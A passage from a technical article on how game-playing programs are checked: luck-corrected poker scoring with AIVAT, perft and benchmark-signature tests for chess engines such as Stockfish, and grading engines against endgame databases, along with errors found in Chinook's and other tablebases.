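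The average survives because outcome o occurs with probability p(o). The average correction is therefore

Σ p(o) × [Σ p(a)u(a) − u(o)] = Σ p(a)u(a) − Σ p(o)u(o) = 0.

The two sums are identical except for notation. The score is unbiased for any values u, provided the probabilities are right. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved the converse, that every unbiased way of scoring a hand is equivalent to a correction of this kind for some choice of values. More accurate values give lower variance.

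The correction for the program's decisions works like the one for the cards. Suppose the program's strategy is to bluff 20% of the time and fold otherwise, and the opponent has a strong hand. The estimator, which can use both players' cards after the match, gives the bluff a value of −6 chips and the fold a value of −1. The strategy's average is therefore 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2. The correction is this average minus the value of the action the program took, which is +4 if it bluffed and −1 if it folded. Like the card corrections, these average zero, since 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0. The opponent's decisions get no correction because nobody knows their probabilities.

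AIVAT also averages over cards the program might have held. The opponent cannot see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever those cards were. AIVAT can therefore use one hand to work out what would have happened with many other holdings, weighting each by how likely the program was to bet as it did with those cards. Johanson used this idea, together with the 2006 correction for cards, to rescore the Polaris matches. In the second match of 2007, a loss of 319 to Laak became a win of 66, and a win of 503 against Eslami shrank to 59. Polaris had officially lost the event, with one win, two losses and a tie, but the new scores put it ahead in all four matches, significantly in three.

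### How much variance it removes

Burch and colleagues compared the methods on their million hands of no-limit hold'em, using a deliberately crude estimator that could not distinguish most card situations. The last column applies the calculation above to each standard deviation.

| Method | Standard deviation (mbb per hand) | Hands for a margin of ±50 mbb |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 12,981 | 259,000 |
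| MIVAT | 10,647 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT, averaging over possible cards | 8,037 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 4,048 | 25,000 |

In Leduc hold'em, a tiny game made for research, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation using nearly perfect calculated values. When a program that called or raised at random replaced one player, those values became wrong and the reduction fell to 75%, but the estimate stayed accurate. The true edge was 0.694 chips per hand. After 100,000 hands, AIVAT estimated it at 0.691, while counting chips gave 0.717.

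### DeepStack against 33 professionals

Researchers at the University of Alberta and two Czech universities used AIVAT to evaluate DeepStack, their program for heads-up no-limit hold'em. In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. The organisers asked each to play 3,000 hands, and 11 did. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 220. AIVAT changed the estimate only slightly, to 486, but cut the margin of error to 40.

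DeepStack won by so much that its raw total was statistically significant even without the corrections. If its edge had been 50 mbb, the developers would have needed about 870,000 hands to reduce the raw total's margin of error to 50 mbb. The corrections mattered more for individual opponents, as these results from Moravčík and colleagues show.

| Opponent (3,000 hands each) | DeepStack's raw win rate (mbb per hand) | After AIVAT |
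|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

By chips alone, DeepStack had a significant lead over 4 of the 11 players who finished and trailed 3. After the corrections for luck, it led all 11, significantly in every case except Sturc's. The organisers awarded the prizes by AIVAT score. Lesnoy would have come second by chips but finished eighth.

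*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), an expanded version of the 2016 paper, reports an 85% reduction in standard deviation, which makes one hand as informative as 44 without the method. The margins of error for the whole pool, 220 without AIVAT and 40 with it, imply a factor closer to 30. The paper also reports 28 knockout matches, each played until one side ran out of chips. DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, which is almost no evidence of who was better. Using each side's share of the chips as the value, AIVAT estimated DeepStack's chance of winning a match at 59%, give or take 1.8 points.

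These figures are averages against the players who took part, some of whom played fewer than 100 hands. DeepStack's developers tested its worst-case performance separately.

### Using an evaluator without trusting it

The estimates for DeepStack's matches came from DeepStack's own value function, the neural network it uses to choose its moves. Errors in these estimates make AIVAT's scores less precise but don't bias them, as they normally would if a program graded its own play. If DeepStack overrates a certain hand, the correction subtracts too much whenever it receives that hand and adds back too much whenever it doesn't, and the two errors cancel on average.

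A poor evaluator can still make results much less precise. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, corrected for luck in 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played at a table with five professionals. Their estimator, trained on only 1,000 hands at a time, raised the standard error from 88 mbb to 99. Giving less weight to the hands where its estimates were least certain lowered the standard error to 75, though such weighting can bring bias back if the weights are related to the results.

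The guarantee also depends on fixing the values before anyone sees the hands. Suppose the program in the two-card game draws the high card in six hands out of ten. Someone who knows this can assign a value of −1,000 to the high card and +1,000 to the low card. The corrections then add 1,000 chips six times and subtract 1,000 four times, which raises the program's average by 200 chips per hand. Swapping the signs lowers the average by 200 instead. The proof does not cover this case, because it averages over the cards while holding the values constant.

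Kim and Sandholm tuned the values to fit the Pluribus hands and obtained overwhelming statistical evidence that each of the 14 players had won, and equally overwhelming evidence that each had lost. Even when they tuned the values only to minimise the variance, every player appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. They know of no published use of AIVAT with this fault. DeepStack's developers, for example, trained its network before the matches.

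Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that AIVAT can evaluate any game, not just poker. However, researchers must know the probabilities of the chance events, which in poker follow from the deck. They also need the complete record of each hand, including the cards of players who folded. Without those cards, averaging over possible holdings can introduce bias.

To get the full benefit, developers must also know at least one player's strategy, including the probability of each action for every hand that player could have held. Pluribus lost 70 mbb per hand in chips, with a standard error of 88. Its developers knew its probabilities, so they could use AIVAT, which estimated that it had won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm had only records of the hands, so they could correct only for the luck of the cards. MIVAT, with White and Bowling's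 method of learning values, reduced the standard error only to 85. Polaris's developers lost some of the information they needed for a 2008 match in which it switched between five strategies, because a technical error erased the record of which one it had used for each hand. Johanson could still correct that match for the luck of the cards, but could not average over the hands Polaris might have held.

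## Exact tests of the rules and the code

A rare bug can go unnoticed even in a very long match. But much of an engine's work requires no judgment, so developers can test it exactly.

### Counting every sequence of moves

Programmers use a count called perft, short for "performance test", to check the part of the engine that lists the legal moves. The engine plays every legal move from a position, then every legal reply, and so on to a set depth, and counts the sequences. From the opening position in chess, White has 20 moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 sequences. The totals for three and four single moves are 8,902 and 197,281, and a program that gets any other number has a bug.

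Programmers trust these totals because independent programs agree on them. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft*, a program written in Cobol counted the 8,902 sequences in 1978. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, recalled running two versions of an earlier program, one in FORTRAN and one in assembly language, and debugging them until their counts matched. The record is Ankan Banerjee's 2017 count of about 2 × 10²¹ sequences at depth 15. To save time, programs use numeric keys to store the counts for positions they have already processed. Two positions can occasionally share a key, so Banerjee ran the whole computation twice with different keys.

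A wrong total also helps the programmer find the bug. In *strange perft results*, flok had the right totals for the first three depths but 197,702 for the fourth, which is 421 too many. Other forum members recommended a variant called divide, which splits the total by first move. For example, 13,160 of the 197,281 legal sequences start with White advancing the king's pawn two squares. If the engine's count for that move is wrong, the programmer plays it, runs divide again at depth three, and follows the reply with the wrong count. Within four steps, this leads to a position where the engine lists an illegal move or omits a legal one.

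The depth of the first wrong total can also help identify the bug. White can give check on the third single move at the earliest, so an engine that ignores checks can first go wrong on the fourth. Sven Schüle estimated that ignoring checks would add about 308 sequences, and he suspected a second bug, such as letting the king move into check. Álvaro Begué deliberately broke a working program so that it left its king in check, and got 197,742, which was close to flok's total but not the same.

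If flok's engine did have two bugs, both added sequences. If one had instead left out as many legal sequences as the other added illegal ones, the total would have been right. Programmers guard against this by testing many positions and by counting some kinds of move separately. The zurichess engine's perft tool has separate columns for captures, en passant, castling and promotions. En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. Programmers agree less on some of these subtotals than on the totals. A contributor to *Are the perft results wrong on the CPW?* counted 2,645 double checks from a popular test position, while the wiki listed 2,637.

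Special moves cause many of the errors. A contributor to *perft test* described a position with a white pawn and a black pawn side by side between White's rook and Black's king. When White captures en passant, both pawns leave the row and the rook gives check. An engine that overlooks this check will then list knight moves that leave Black's king in check.

Castling caused a similar problem in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. In the thread *Chess960 / Fischer Random Perft Wiki Results* (2020), Erin Dame traced wrong totals to positions such as one with a black queen on a1, a white rook on b1 and the white king on c1. Castling there is illegal because it would move the rook to d1 and leave the king on c1, with nothing between it and the queen. Jonathan Kreuzer, the developer of another engine, read the thread and found the same fault in that engine.

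Someone still has to compare the totals carefully. In *Illegal king captures generated during qsearch despite legal move filtering*, Kulkarni described an engine's perft results as completely correct, but the total posted for depth five was 4,895,892 instead of 4,865,609.

### Bugs in positions that no test included

A perft test can cover hundreds of billions of positions and still miss a bug. In *You gotta love Perft... just not too much!*, Bryant describes testing the engine Colossus with perft so thoroughly that it seemed safe to bet it had no bugs. Then Colossus reported a mate in 8 in a position where the fastest known mate took 89 moves. At the end of the line it gave, White's queen checked along the first row. Black could block the check by advancing a pawn to that row and promoting it. This gave Black four legal replies, one for each piece the pawn could become, but Colossus found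 none of them and counted the position as checkmate. The bug affected only Black's promoting pawns, so Colossus handled the mirror-image position for White correctly.

From the position one move earlier, a count to depth two should give 390, and this bug would have made it 386. A tiny test would have caught the bug if anyone had thought of the position. Martin Sedlak therefore recommended a small set of artificial positions that cover the awkward cases, which takes milliseconds to run. Uri Blass replied that nobody can think of all the awkward cases in advance, and preferred shallow counts from millions of positions in real games. He had once believed that two pieces could never give check along a row and a column at the same time, but they can when a pawn captures and promotes to a rook.

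Stockfish's developers add positions to the perft tests as they find bugs. In February 2025 they merged a small simplification that saved six processor instructions and, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250227-1938* (2025), was not supposed to change the engine's behaviour. They withdrew it the next day and restored it three weeks later. According to Next Chess Move, a function for detecting checks had caused illegal moves, and the developers added the problem position to the perft tests a minute after restoring the change.

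### One number for the whole search

Perft tests move generation but not the search. To test the search, Stockfish's developers count the positions the engine examines in a fixed benchmark. This count, called the signature, is also submitted to Fishtest. It can reveal small changes in the engine's behavior. If the score of one position changes by a centipawn, the engine may prune a different branch, and the count will usually change.

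Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines* require every log entry to end with either the new signature or the words "No functional change". Tidying the code should not alter the signature. Larger tidy-ups usually need a test match as well, which can expose a crash or a loss of speed.

A new signature means that the search has changed, but the change isn't necessarily a fault. In January 2019, a simplification of the castling code altered the signature only because it made the engine try moves in a different order. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190104-1323* (2019) records that the developers used perft to confirm that the moves themselves were right.

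The developers also automated the comparison. In *travis.yml*, an older set of instructions for the automated tests, the computer reads the expected number from the log and compiles the engine in several ways, for 32-bit and 64-bit processors, with and without optimisation. Every build must give the same number. One test also doubles the engine's internal unit of search depth, which should not change the number.

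An unexpected signature can reveal a bug outside the change being tested. In August 2025 a contributor noticed a wrong signature while testing another change. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250817-2035* (2025) traces it to a function that read a list of moves before the engine had set where the list ended. The main version had the same bug, but it very rarely had any effect.

An unchanged signature is weaker evidence. Chess engines often let one side pass, to see whether its position is good even without a move. In 2020 Stockfish had a bug that marked the wrong stored score as out of date after such a pass. The search used that score so rarely that fixing the bug didn't change the current version's signature, although it would have changed the previous version's, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200908-2053* (2020).

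### Repeating a search and watching the memory

The signature is useful only if the same engine gives the same number every time. The search must therefore stop at a fixed depth or number of positions, because a search that stops by the clock gets slightly further on some runs than on others. It must also use a single thread, because multiple threads share a table of earlier results and the order in which they fill it varies. With multiple threads, the engine may choose a different move from run to run, according to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, which describes a test of processor speed based on Stockfish. Stockfish's developers added a script in January 2017 to verify that the search was repeatable, along with scripts for the signature, perft and memory errors, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170109-0930* (2017).

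Memory errors need their own test because a program can read past the end of a list and still play a sensible move. The memory script runs short searches under Valgrind, which monitors a program's memory use, and with sanitizers, checks that the compiler builds into the engine. One sanitizer checks for data races, in which two threads use the same piece of memory at once and at least one of them changes it. Debian's copy of the script, *instrumented.sh*, ignores races in the shared table of results, presumably because preventing them would slow the search, so it wouldn't report a harmful race there either.

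The tests themselves can have bugs. Next Chess Move's *Port instrumented testing to python* records that the memory tests had been flawed for "an unknown amount of time" before the developers rewrote them.

### Playing out an announced mate

When an engine announces a forced mate, it displays the moves it has calculated for both sides. A short program can play them out and check that every move is legal, that the game isn't drawn along the way, and that the line ends in checkmate after the announced number of moves. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240615-1006* (2024) records that the developers added this check to Stockfish's automated tests, with 2,000 positions. The checking program needs its own correct implementation of the rules, because with Colossus's move generator it would have accepted the false mate.

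This check works even when a search is not repeatable, because any mate the engine reports must be correct. The developers therefore also run it with four threads, hoping to catch threading bugs.

Playing out one line doesn't prove that the mate is forced, because a proof would have to cover every legal defence. A contributor to the Lichess thread *So “forced” means “irresistible in practice” but not “irresistible in theory”* wrote that Stockfish is very careful not to announce wrong mates, but quoted a maintainer's warning that there is "no rock-solid guarantee".

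The check also doesn't cover mates that the engine misses, and a stronger engine doesn't always find more mates. In *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, Uski gave three versions of Stockfish ten seconds for each of 600 long mates. Version 19 found 243, and the much weaker version 11 found 288.

Stockfish's developers have even accepted a small loss of strength to make its output correct. When the engine displayed several lines at once, it could show an old score beside a new line. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260609-1736* (2026) records that the developers merged a correction although it failed its long match, with 224,168 wins, 225,282 losses and 441,070 draws. That is a loss of about 0.4 Elo, perhaps because the extra bookkeeping slowed the engine slightly.

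### Neural networks on different processors

Different processors may carry out the calculations for a network's score in different orders. With ordinary decimal-point arithmetic, the order matters because the computer rounds after each step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Developers who use such arithmetic can only require outputs to agree within some tolerance, so they may miss a small fault. Stockfish's network mostly uses whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same answer in any order, so its developers can require the signature to match exactly on every processor.

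The network's input is harder to check by eye. Leela's network takes 112 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, according to Leela Chess Zero's documentation. A programmer must put the grids in the right order and orient them for the player whose turn it is. Balaz (2020), in *Input planes for neural network*, had to ask which corner of the grid stood for which corner of the board. A mistake would not cause a crash, because the network turns any set of 112 grids into a score.

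Stockfish had an input error of this kind in late 2025. Its network had recently gained inputs showing which pieces are under threat. To save time, the engine updates only the inputs that a move affects. On one type of processor, the code that tracked these threats made an update that it should have made only when placing a piece on the board. The standard signature was still correct, and the error appeared only in a deeper search of the test positions, in which the faulty build examined 218,349,728 positions and a build for another processor examined 178,140,156. The two numbers matched after the correction, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251203-1132* (2025) records.

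Players would hardly have noticed the error. In a match of 39,328 games, the corrected version finished about 2 Elo ahead of the faulty one, with a margin of error nearly as large. However, only machines with the affected processor could have shown a difference. In March 2026, another error in threat tracking produced wrong signatures on the same type of processor. This time the developers added a position to the benchmark, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260307-2128* (2026).

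### Faults outside the tests

For the positions and settings they cover, these tests can rule out illegal moves, accidental changes to the search, differences between processors, and reported mates that don't end in checkmate. The same faults can persist in code the tests never run. In July 2026 Stockfish's developers fixed a crash that occurred only when a user set the engine to play below full strength. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) notes that the signature was unaffected, because the benchmark never uses that setting.

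Perft cannot test some rules, such as draws by repetition, so it could not have exposed the rare error with repeated positions, en passant and pins that Stockfish 18 corrected. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, and two positions count as the same only if the same moves are possible in both. A position that allows an en passant capture therefore differs from one that looks identical but does not allow it. But if the capturing pawn is pinned, so that moving it would expose its own king, the capture is illegal and the positions are the same. An engine that records the possible capture without checking for the pin can miss the repetition and still get every perft total right, because it rejects the illegal capture when it lists the moves. Stockfish now records an en passant capture only if it is legal, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260415-1835*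 (2026).

None of these tests detects an error of judgment. If a network has learned to overrate a hopeless position, every processor computes the same wrong score, the signature matches, and the engine plays a legal but losing move.

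## Endgame databases as answer keys, and the errors found in them

In chess and checkers, computers have worked out the result of every position with only a few pieces left and stored the results in endgame databases, which chess players call tablebases. Researchers can use these databases to check an engine's moves one at a time, as experts did before engines overtook them, and identify moves that are legal but losing. But the database entries also come from computer programs, and nobody can tell by looking whether they are right. The builders had to find ways to test their databases, and some errors got past the tests.

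### Working backwards from finished games

Programs build these databases by retrograde analysis, which starts with finished games and works backwards. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* credits Richard Bellman with proposing the idea in 1965. The earliest published algorithm for chess dates from 1970.

A small game illustrates the method. Two players take turns moving one token between six positions, and a player who cannot move loses, as in checkers.

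| Position | Possible moves | Result for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | loss |
| B | to A or E | win in 1 move |
| C | to B | loss in 2 |
| D | to C or E | win in 3 |
| E | to D or F | draw |
| F | to B or E | draw |

The program first labels A a loss, because the player there has no move. It then looks for positions with a move to A and finds B, which is a win. Both C and F have a move to B. C has no other move, so it is a loss. A player at F can also go to E, which has no label yet, so F stays unlabelled. D has a move to C and is therefore a win. Only E has a move to D, but a player at E can go to F instead, so E stays unlabelled too. The program can't label any more positions this way. Whoever leaves the loop between E and F loses, so both players stay in it and the two positions are draws.

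A chess program labels every arrangement of, say, king and rook against king, starting with the checkmates. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. Positions that still have no label at the end are draws. Builders begin with the fewest pieces, because a capture leads to a position in a smaller database. Some databases store only the result, and others also store the number of moves to the end of the game.

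### Grading Leela and Stockfish

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used tablebases to grade Leela Chess Zero. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win. They tested every position in nine small endgames, except those in which no legal move could spoil the result. The table adds up their figures for the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million test positions.

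| Leela's network | Elo rating in self-play | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 passes of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1717 | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strongest | 3062 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strongest network made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. It made none with three pieces.

The researchers also used the database to find out what kinds of mistake remained. In queen against rook, a short search removed every mistake in positions where the end was near, and the remaining ones were all in longer endings. In one pawn ending, search made the choice worse. The network alone slightly preferred a winning pawn move, but the search relied on the network's evaluation of a king move that only draws, and still chose that move after 1,600 passes. By 2,700 passes, it had switched to the winning move. In another position, Leela needed about 12,000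 passes to find a win. The researchers could not have found these positions from match results, and no player could have been sure that the moves were wrong.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) graded both engines on endgames with three to five pieces, using a random 1% of the five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish spoiled 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, while Leela spoiled 1.32% and 1.07%. On four groups of four-piece positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes when they were allowed to search 400 positions. The researchers had set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest value Stockfish's rating option then allowed. That option is meant to weaken the engine, so the figures may understate what Stockfish's network had learned.

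The databases revealed one pattern that would have been hard to find any other way. With queen and rook against a lone pawn, Stockfish spoiled only 0.26% of the won positions. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions Stockfish spoiled, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues point out that human players rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn.

### Why a good grade may not carry over

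These studies sample every legal arrangement of a few pieces, including many that rarely occur in games. In chess, the result is also often clear before so few pieces remain. A contributor to the TalkChess thread *Tablebase suggestion* played 50,000 fast games between ordinary Stockfish and a copy that could look up every position with up to six pieces. The copy finished 1.3 Elo ahead, with a margin of error of 1.5. Either Stockfish's mistakes in these endings barely affected its results, or the time spent looking up positions cancelled most of the benefit.

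Endings matter more in checkers than in chess because players must capture whenever they can, and a few exchanges can remove most of the pieces. In *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*, Lake, Schaeffer and Lu called databases pivotal to Chinook's success but said databases had yet to make a significant impact in tournament chess. Trice and Dodgen, in *The 7-Piece Perfect Play Lookup Database for the Game of Checkers*, show a 12-piece position in which Black can force a series of captures that leaves six pieces. White then loses after 102 single moves. A program with a six-piece database can find the win from the 12-piece position without searching those 102 moves.

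The same researchers found a weakness in grading by results alone. They gave two grandmaster-level programs, Wyllie and Kingsrow, a seven-piece position that Black can win in 253 single moves. Both programs could look up whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but not how far away the win was. The defending program had a database with distances and always chose the move that delayed the loss longest. After 196 single moves, Wyllie was still 177 moves from the win and conceded a draw. Kingsrow gave up after 164, with 181 to go. Neither program had made a move that gave up the win, so both would have had a perfect score under the rule that Haque and colleagues used for Leela.

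The success rate also depends on the defender. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports on a network that an AI model built to give mate with king and rook against king. The network succeeded from 61.79% of positions against one optimal defender, but it could force mate against every defence from only 8.66%. An optimal defender picks the moves that last longest against perfect play, and other moves may be harder for an imperfect attacker to handle.

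Good results in chess endings don't necessarily carry over to Go. The board fills up as a Go game goes on, so there is no small set of final positions to list. Researchers can still solve some late endgames exactly, because the unfinished areas no longer affect each other. A program works out each area separately, then uses a mathematical theory to combine the values. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) had such a solver play KataGo, the strongest free Go program, from 120 positions that White should win by half a point. The solver won all 120 games as White. When KataGo played White, with 100 visits per move, it won 109 and lost 11.

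KataGo is far stronger than any human player, but it still lost games it could have won with exact calculation. More search helped much less than in chess. In one test, KataGo examined up to 200,000 positions without finding the only winning move, and put White's chances at 30 to 34% instead of 100%. The researchers derived the test positions from problems that two mathematicians had published to illustrate the theory, so KataGo probably errs less often in ordinary endgames.

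### What the solution of checkers proves

Chinook's developers extended exact knowledge of checkers back to the opening. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a computer proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The proof is a strategy that never loses from the starting position with either colour.

For the proof, retrograde analysis produced databases with the result of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces. A second program then searched forward from the opening until it reached positions in those databases. It could skip most of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions and search only roughly 10¹⁴, because a proof needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves. For example, White has seven replies to Black's opening move from square 9 to square 13. To prove that this move leads to a draw, the developers had to find one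 reply that guarantees White a draw, and show that Black can at least draw against all seven.

Chinook's fallible evaluation helped direct the search. At first the program treated every position with a fairly high score as a win, and completed an outline of the proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold and repeated the process until only proven wins counted. A bad evaluation could waste computing time but not alter the finished proof, much as bad estimates in AIVAT make a poker result less precise without biasing it.

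The checkers proof provides an answer key for only part of the game. Game theorists call checkers weakly solved, meaning that they know the result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. In a strongly solved game they would know the result of every position, but in checkers they know this only for positions with ten or fewer pieces. If an opponent makes a losing mistake early, the proof may not show how to win. Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, far too many to solve this way, and the near-solution of limit poker in 2015 needed a different method.

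Schaeffer and colleagues gave several reasons to trust the proof. They had verified all the computations, and other people had independently repeated some of them. When they compared the main lines with published human analysis, they found errors only in the human analysis. They also argued that a single wrong position 40 moves from the start is extremely unlikely to change the overall result, because the error would have to matter at every step back to the opening. That argument is convincing for an isolated error but weaker for a fault in the program, which could corrupt many related positions at once.

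Checking the proof also means repeating much of it. The stored part contains only about ten million positions, because storing every line down to the databases would have taken tens of terabytes. When a user reaches the end of a stored line, the program searches again for about two minutes to connect it to the databases. The proof therefore depends on both the databases and the search program being correct.

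### The wrong positions in Chinook's databases

The databases had contained errors before. Chinook's developers began computing them in 1989, and by 1996 they had covered all 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces. They spent about 40% of the computing time on verification, but a few thousand positions were still wrong and passed every internal test.

Dodgen and Trice exposed the errors in 2001, when they calculated their own database and the two sets of results disagreed. Chinook's developers acknowledged the errors in a 2003 paper on their ten-piece databases. That paper mentions only Chinook's mistakes, but Hurd and Haworth cite it in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* and write that the comparison found errors on both sides. If they are right, neither database could have served as the answer key for the other. A disagreement shows only that at least one of the two entries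 is wrong, and someone has to work out the position from the rules to find out which.

A few thousand errors among hundreds of billions of positions would hardly ever affect a game, so Chinook's matches could not have revealed them. Checking a random sample would probably have failed too. If 5,000 of 444 billion entries are wrong, a tester who checks a million random entries has about a 1% chance of finding even one error. Comparing two complete databases finds every entry on which they differ.

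Dodgen and Trice's calculation was also a stricter test than another list of wins, draws and losses, because they recorded the number of moves to the end of the game. For every win, their program had to find a sequence of moves that finished the game.

### How a database can be consistent and wrong

The obvious internal test compares every position's label with the labels of the positions one move later. A win must have a move to a loss, every move from a loss must lead to a win, and a draw must have a move to a draw and none to a loss. The miniature game shows three ways wrong labels can pass this test.

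Suppose a memory fault changes F's label to a loss while the program is running. In the next round, the program labels E a win because it has a move to F. The test then finds no error because the two wrong labels are consistent with each other. E has a move to a loss, and both of F's moves, to B and to E, lead to wins. In reality, the players go back and forth between E and F forever.

Distances would reveal this error, because E's win would have to take one move more than F's loss, and F's loss at least one move more than E's win, which is impossible. Another remedy is to start again from the finished games and accept a position as won only when the win follows from positions already accepted, so E and F would never qualify. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes a check of this kind for a winning strategy stored as a table.

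An error can also come from a smaller database. Suppose a player reaches A by a capture, so the program copies A's result from a database with fewer pieces, but the copied result is a draw instead of a loss. With no lost position to start from, the program labels B, C, D, E and F as draws. These labels are consistent, so a test that looks only at these five positions and assumes A's label is correct will pass them. Checking distances doesn't help, because there are no wins to measure. A check within one endgame therefore cannot find errors copied from another. Hurd and Haworth report the Chinook team's warning about this problem.

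In the third case, the program implements the rules incorrectly. If it omits the move from E to F, it is left with only the move to D, so it labels E a loss and F a win. A checking program that uses the same list of moves will confirm both labels and their distances. As with announced mates, the checker needs its own implementation of the rules.

### A checker that shared its code

Eugene Nalimov wrote the program that built the most widely used chess endgame databases of the 2000s. He ran a separate check on each database after generating it, and found faults in some of them. But Nalimov told Hurd and Haworth that the checking program shared 80% of its code with the generator, so a mistake in the shared code could have affected both.

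Nalimov's tables also agreed with another set, by Christoph Wirth, on the number of mutual zugzwangs in every endgame with up to five pieces. A mutual zugzwang is a position in which each side would do worse if it had to move. The match was good evidence that the results were right, because such positions are rare and depend on the exact result with either side to move. But comparing zugzwangs could not reveal that some of Wirth's distances were one move too long because he had used software that assumed the winning side always makes the capture that ends a phase of play.

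Nobody had found an error in Nalimov's tables by the time of the survey, but for a while his statistics undercounted the drawn positions in some endgames. This happened because the program stored the count in a 32-bit number, which restarts from zero after about 4.3 billion.

### Bugs that spread, and faults in the machines

Hurd and Haworth collected errors from every stage of a database's life. One of them, the KNNK (king and two knights against king) bug, shows how an error spreads from small databases to larger ones. Two knights can't force mate against good defence, but in some positions the defender is already mated or can be mated in one move. In endgames like this one, where no mate takes longer than one move, the database generator FEG failed to record the positions that were already mate.

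The bug affected only seven four-piece endgames, but FEG used those results to build larger databases, and the fault spread to 35 five-piece endgames. Marc Bourzutschky then used FEG for six-piece endgames and got many wrong results before noticing the problem. The argument about isolated errors in checkers does not apply to systematic faults like this one.

Some errors came from compilers and hardware. When Chinook's developers moved to 64-bit computers, they found that some compilers still used 32-bit numbers for part of the work, which corrupted the results. They also encountered faulty processors, memory and disks. They added a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, to each block of data. If a disk or a transfer changes the block, the checksum no longer matches. The checksum doesn't help if the block was already wrong when the program wrote it, because the program calculates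 the checksum from that wrong data.

Builders also confused files. A large database depends on hundreds of smaller ones, and the files of the time did not record which endgame or which kind of distance they contained. John Tamplin, who computed several kinds, had to sort the files carefully into directories. He made one mistake, which a verification run caught.

### Correct data, wrongly read

A program with a perfect database can still lose a game if it reads the data incorrectly. At the 2002 World Computer-Checkers Championship, Kingsrow lost an otherwise drawn game this way, and with it any chance of the title. According to Hurd and Haworth, the database files were intact but the code for reading them was faulty. Testing the files would therefore not have revealed the fault.

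Chess programs can make a similar mistake with distances. Some tables give the number of moves to mate, and others the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move. Hurd and Haworth describe a position in which White's queen can take an undefended rook. An engine that mistakes the distance to the next capture or pawn move for the distance to mate will not take the rook. After the capture, mate is still several moves away, but after a queen check the next capture is only a move or two away. The engine chooses the smaller number and gives check, then faces the same choice on the next move, so it can keep checking indefinitely without taking the rook.

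People misread the tables too. Ken Thompson's early databases counted distances from Black's next turn, so the numbers were one lower than most readers would expect. This nearly introduced a systematic error into a new edition of John Nunn's book on endings without pawns. Thompson also warned that one of the tables was correct only if pawns always promote to queens. Another researcher later reported an "error" in that table that came from this restriction.

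Hurd and Haworth recommend that every endgame database file include a description of what its numbers mean, a signature for detecting changes, and a record of how its author produced and checked it. A program could then reject a file of the wrong kind.

### Tables proved from the rules of chess

Comparing two databases can miss an error that both share. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005), Hurd tried to avoid the comparison by using formal proof to derive the table entries from the rules of chess. The work used HOL4, a theorem prover, which accepts a statement only if it follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic.

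Hurd first translated the official laws of chess into about 60 logical definitions. The rook's move, for instance, was defined as a move between two different squares on the same row or column without jumping over pieces. The prover then established which positions are checkmate. From these it derived the positions where White can force mate in one move, then two, and so on. This is retrograde analysis again, with a proof at each step that the new set of positions is correct.

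Even four-piece endgames have tens of millions of winning positions, too many to prove one by one. Hurd therefore stored each set of positions as a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions about where the pieces stand. A user can look up a single position and receive a theorem, for example that White can force mate within 15 moves but not within 14. The tables cover all endgames with up to four pieces, without pawns or castling, and the numbers agree with Nalimov's.

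A proof of this kind still depends on several things that nobody has proved.

- The definitions must match the real rules. Hurd had to state explicitly that every piece stands on the board, because the definitions would otherwise have described chess on an infinite board. To make the definitions easier for a reader to check, Hurd described the basic moves much as a beginner's chess book would, instead of following the letter of the rulebook.
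- The theorem prover must be sound. Only a small core of it, typically a few hundred lines, has to be right, because every proof passes through that core.
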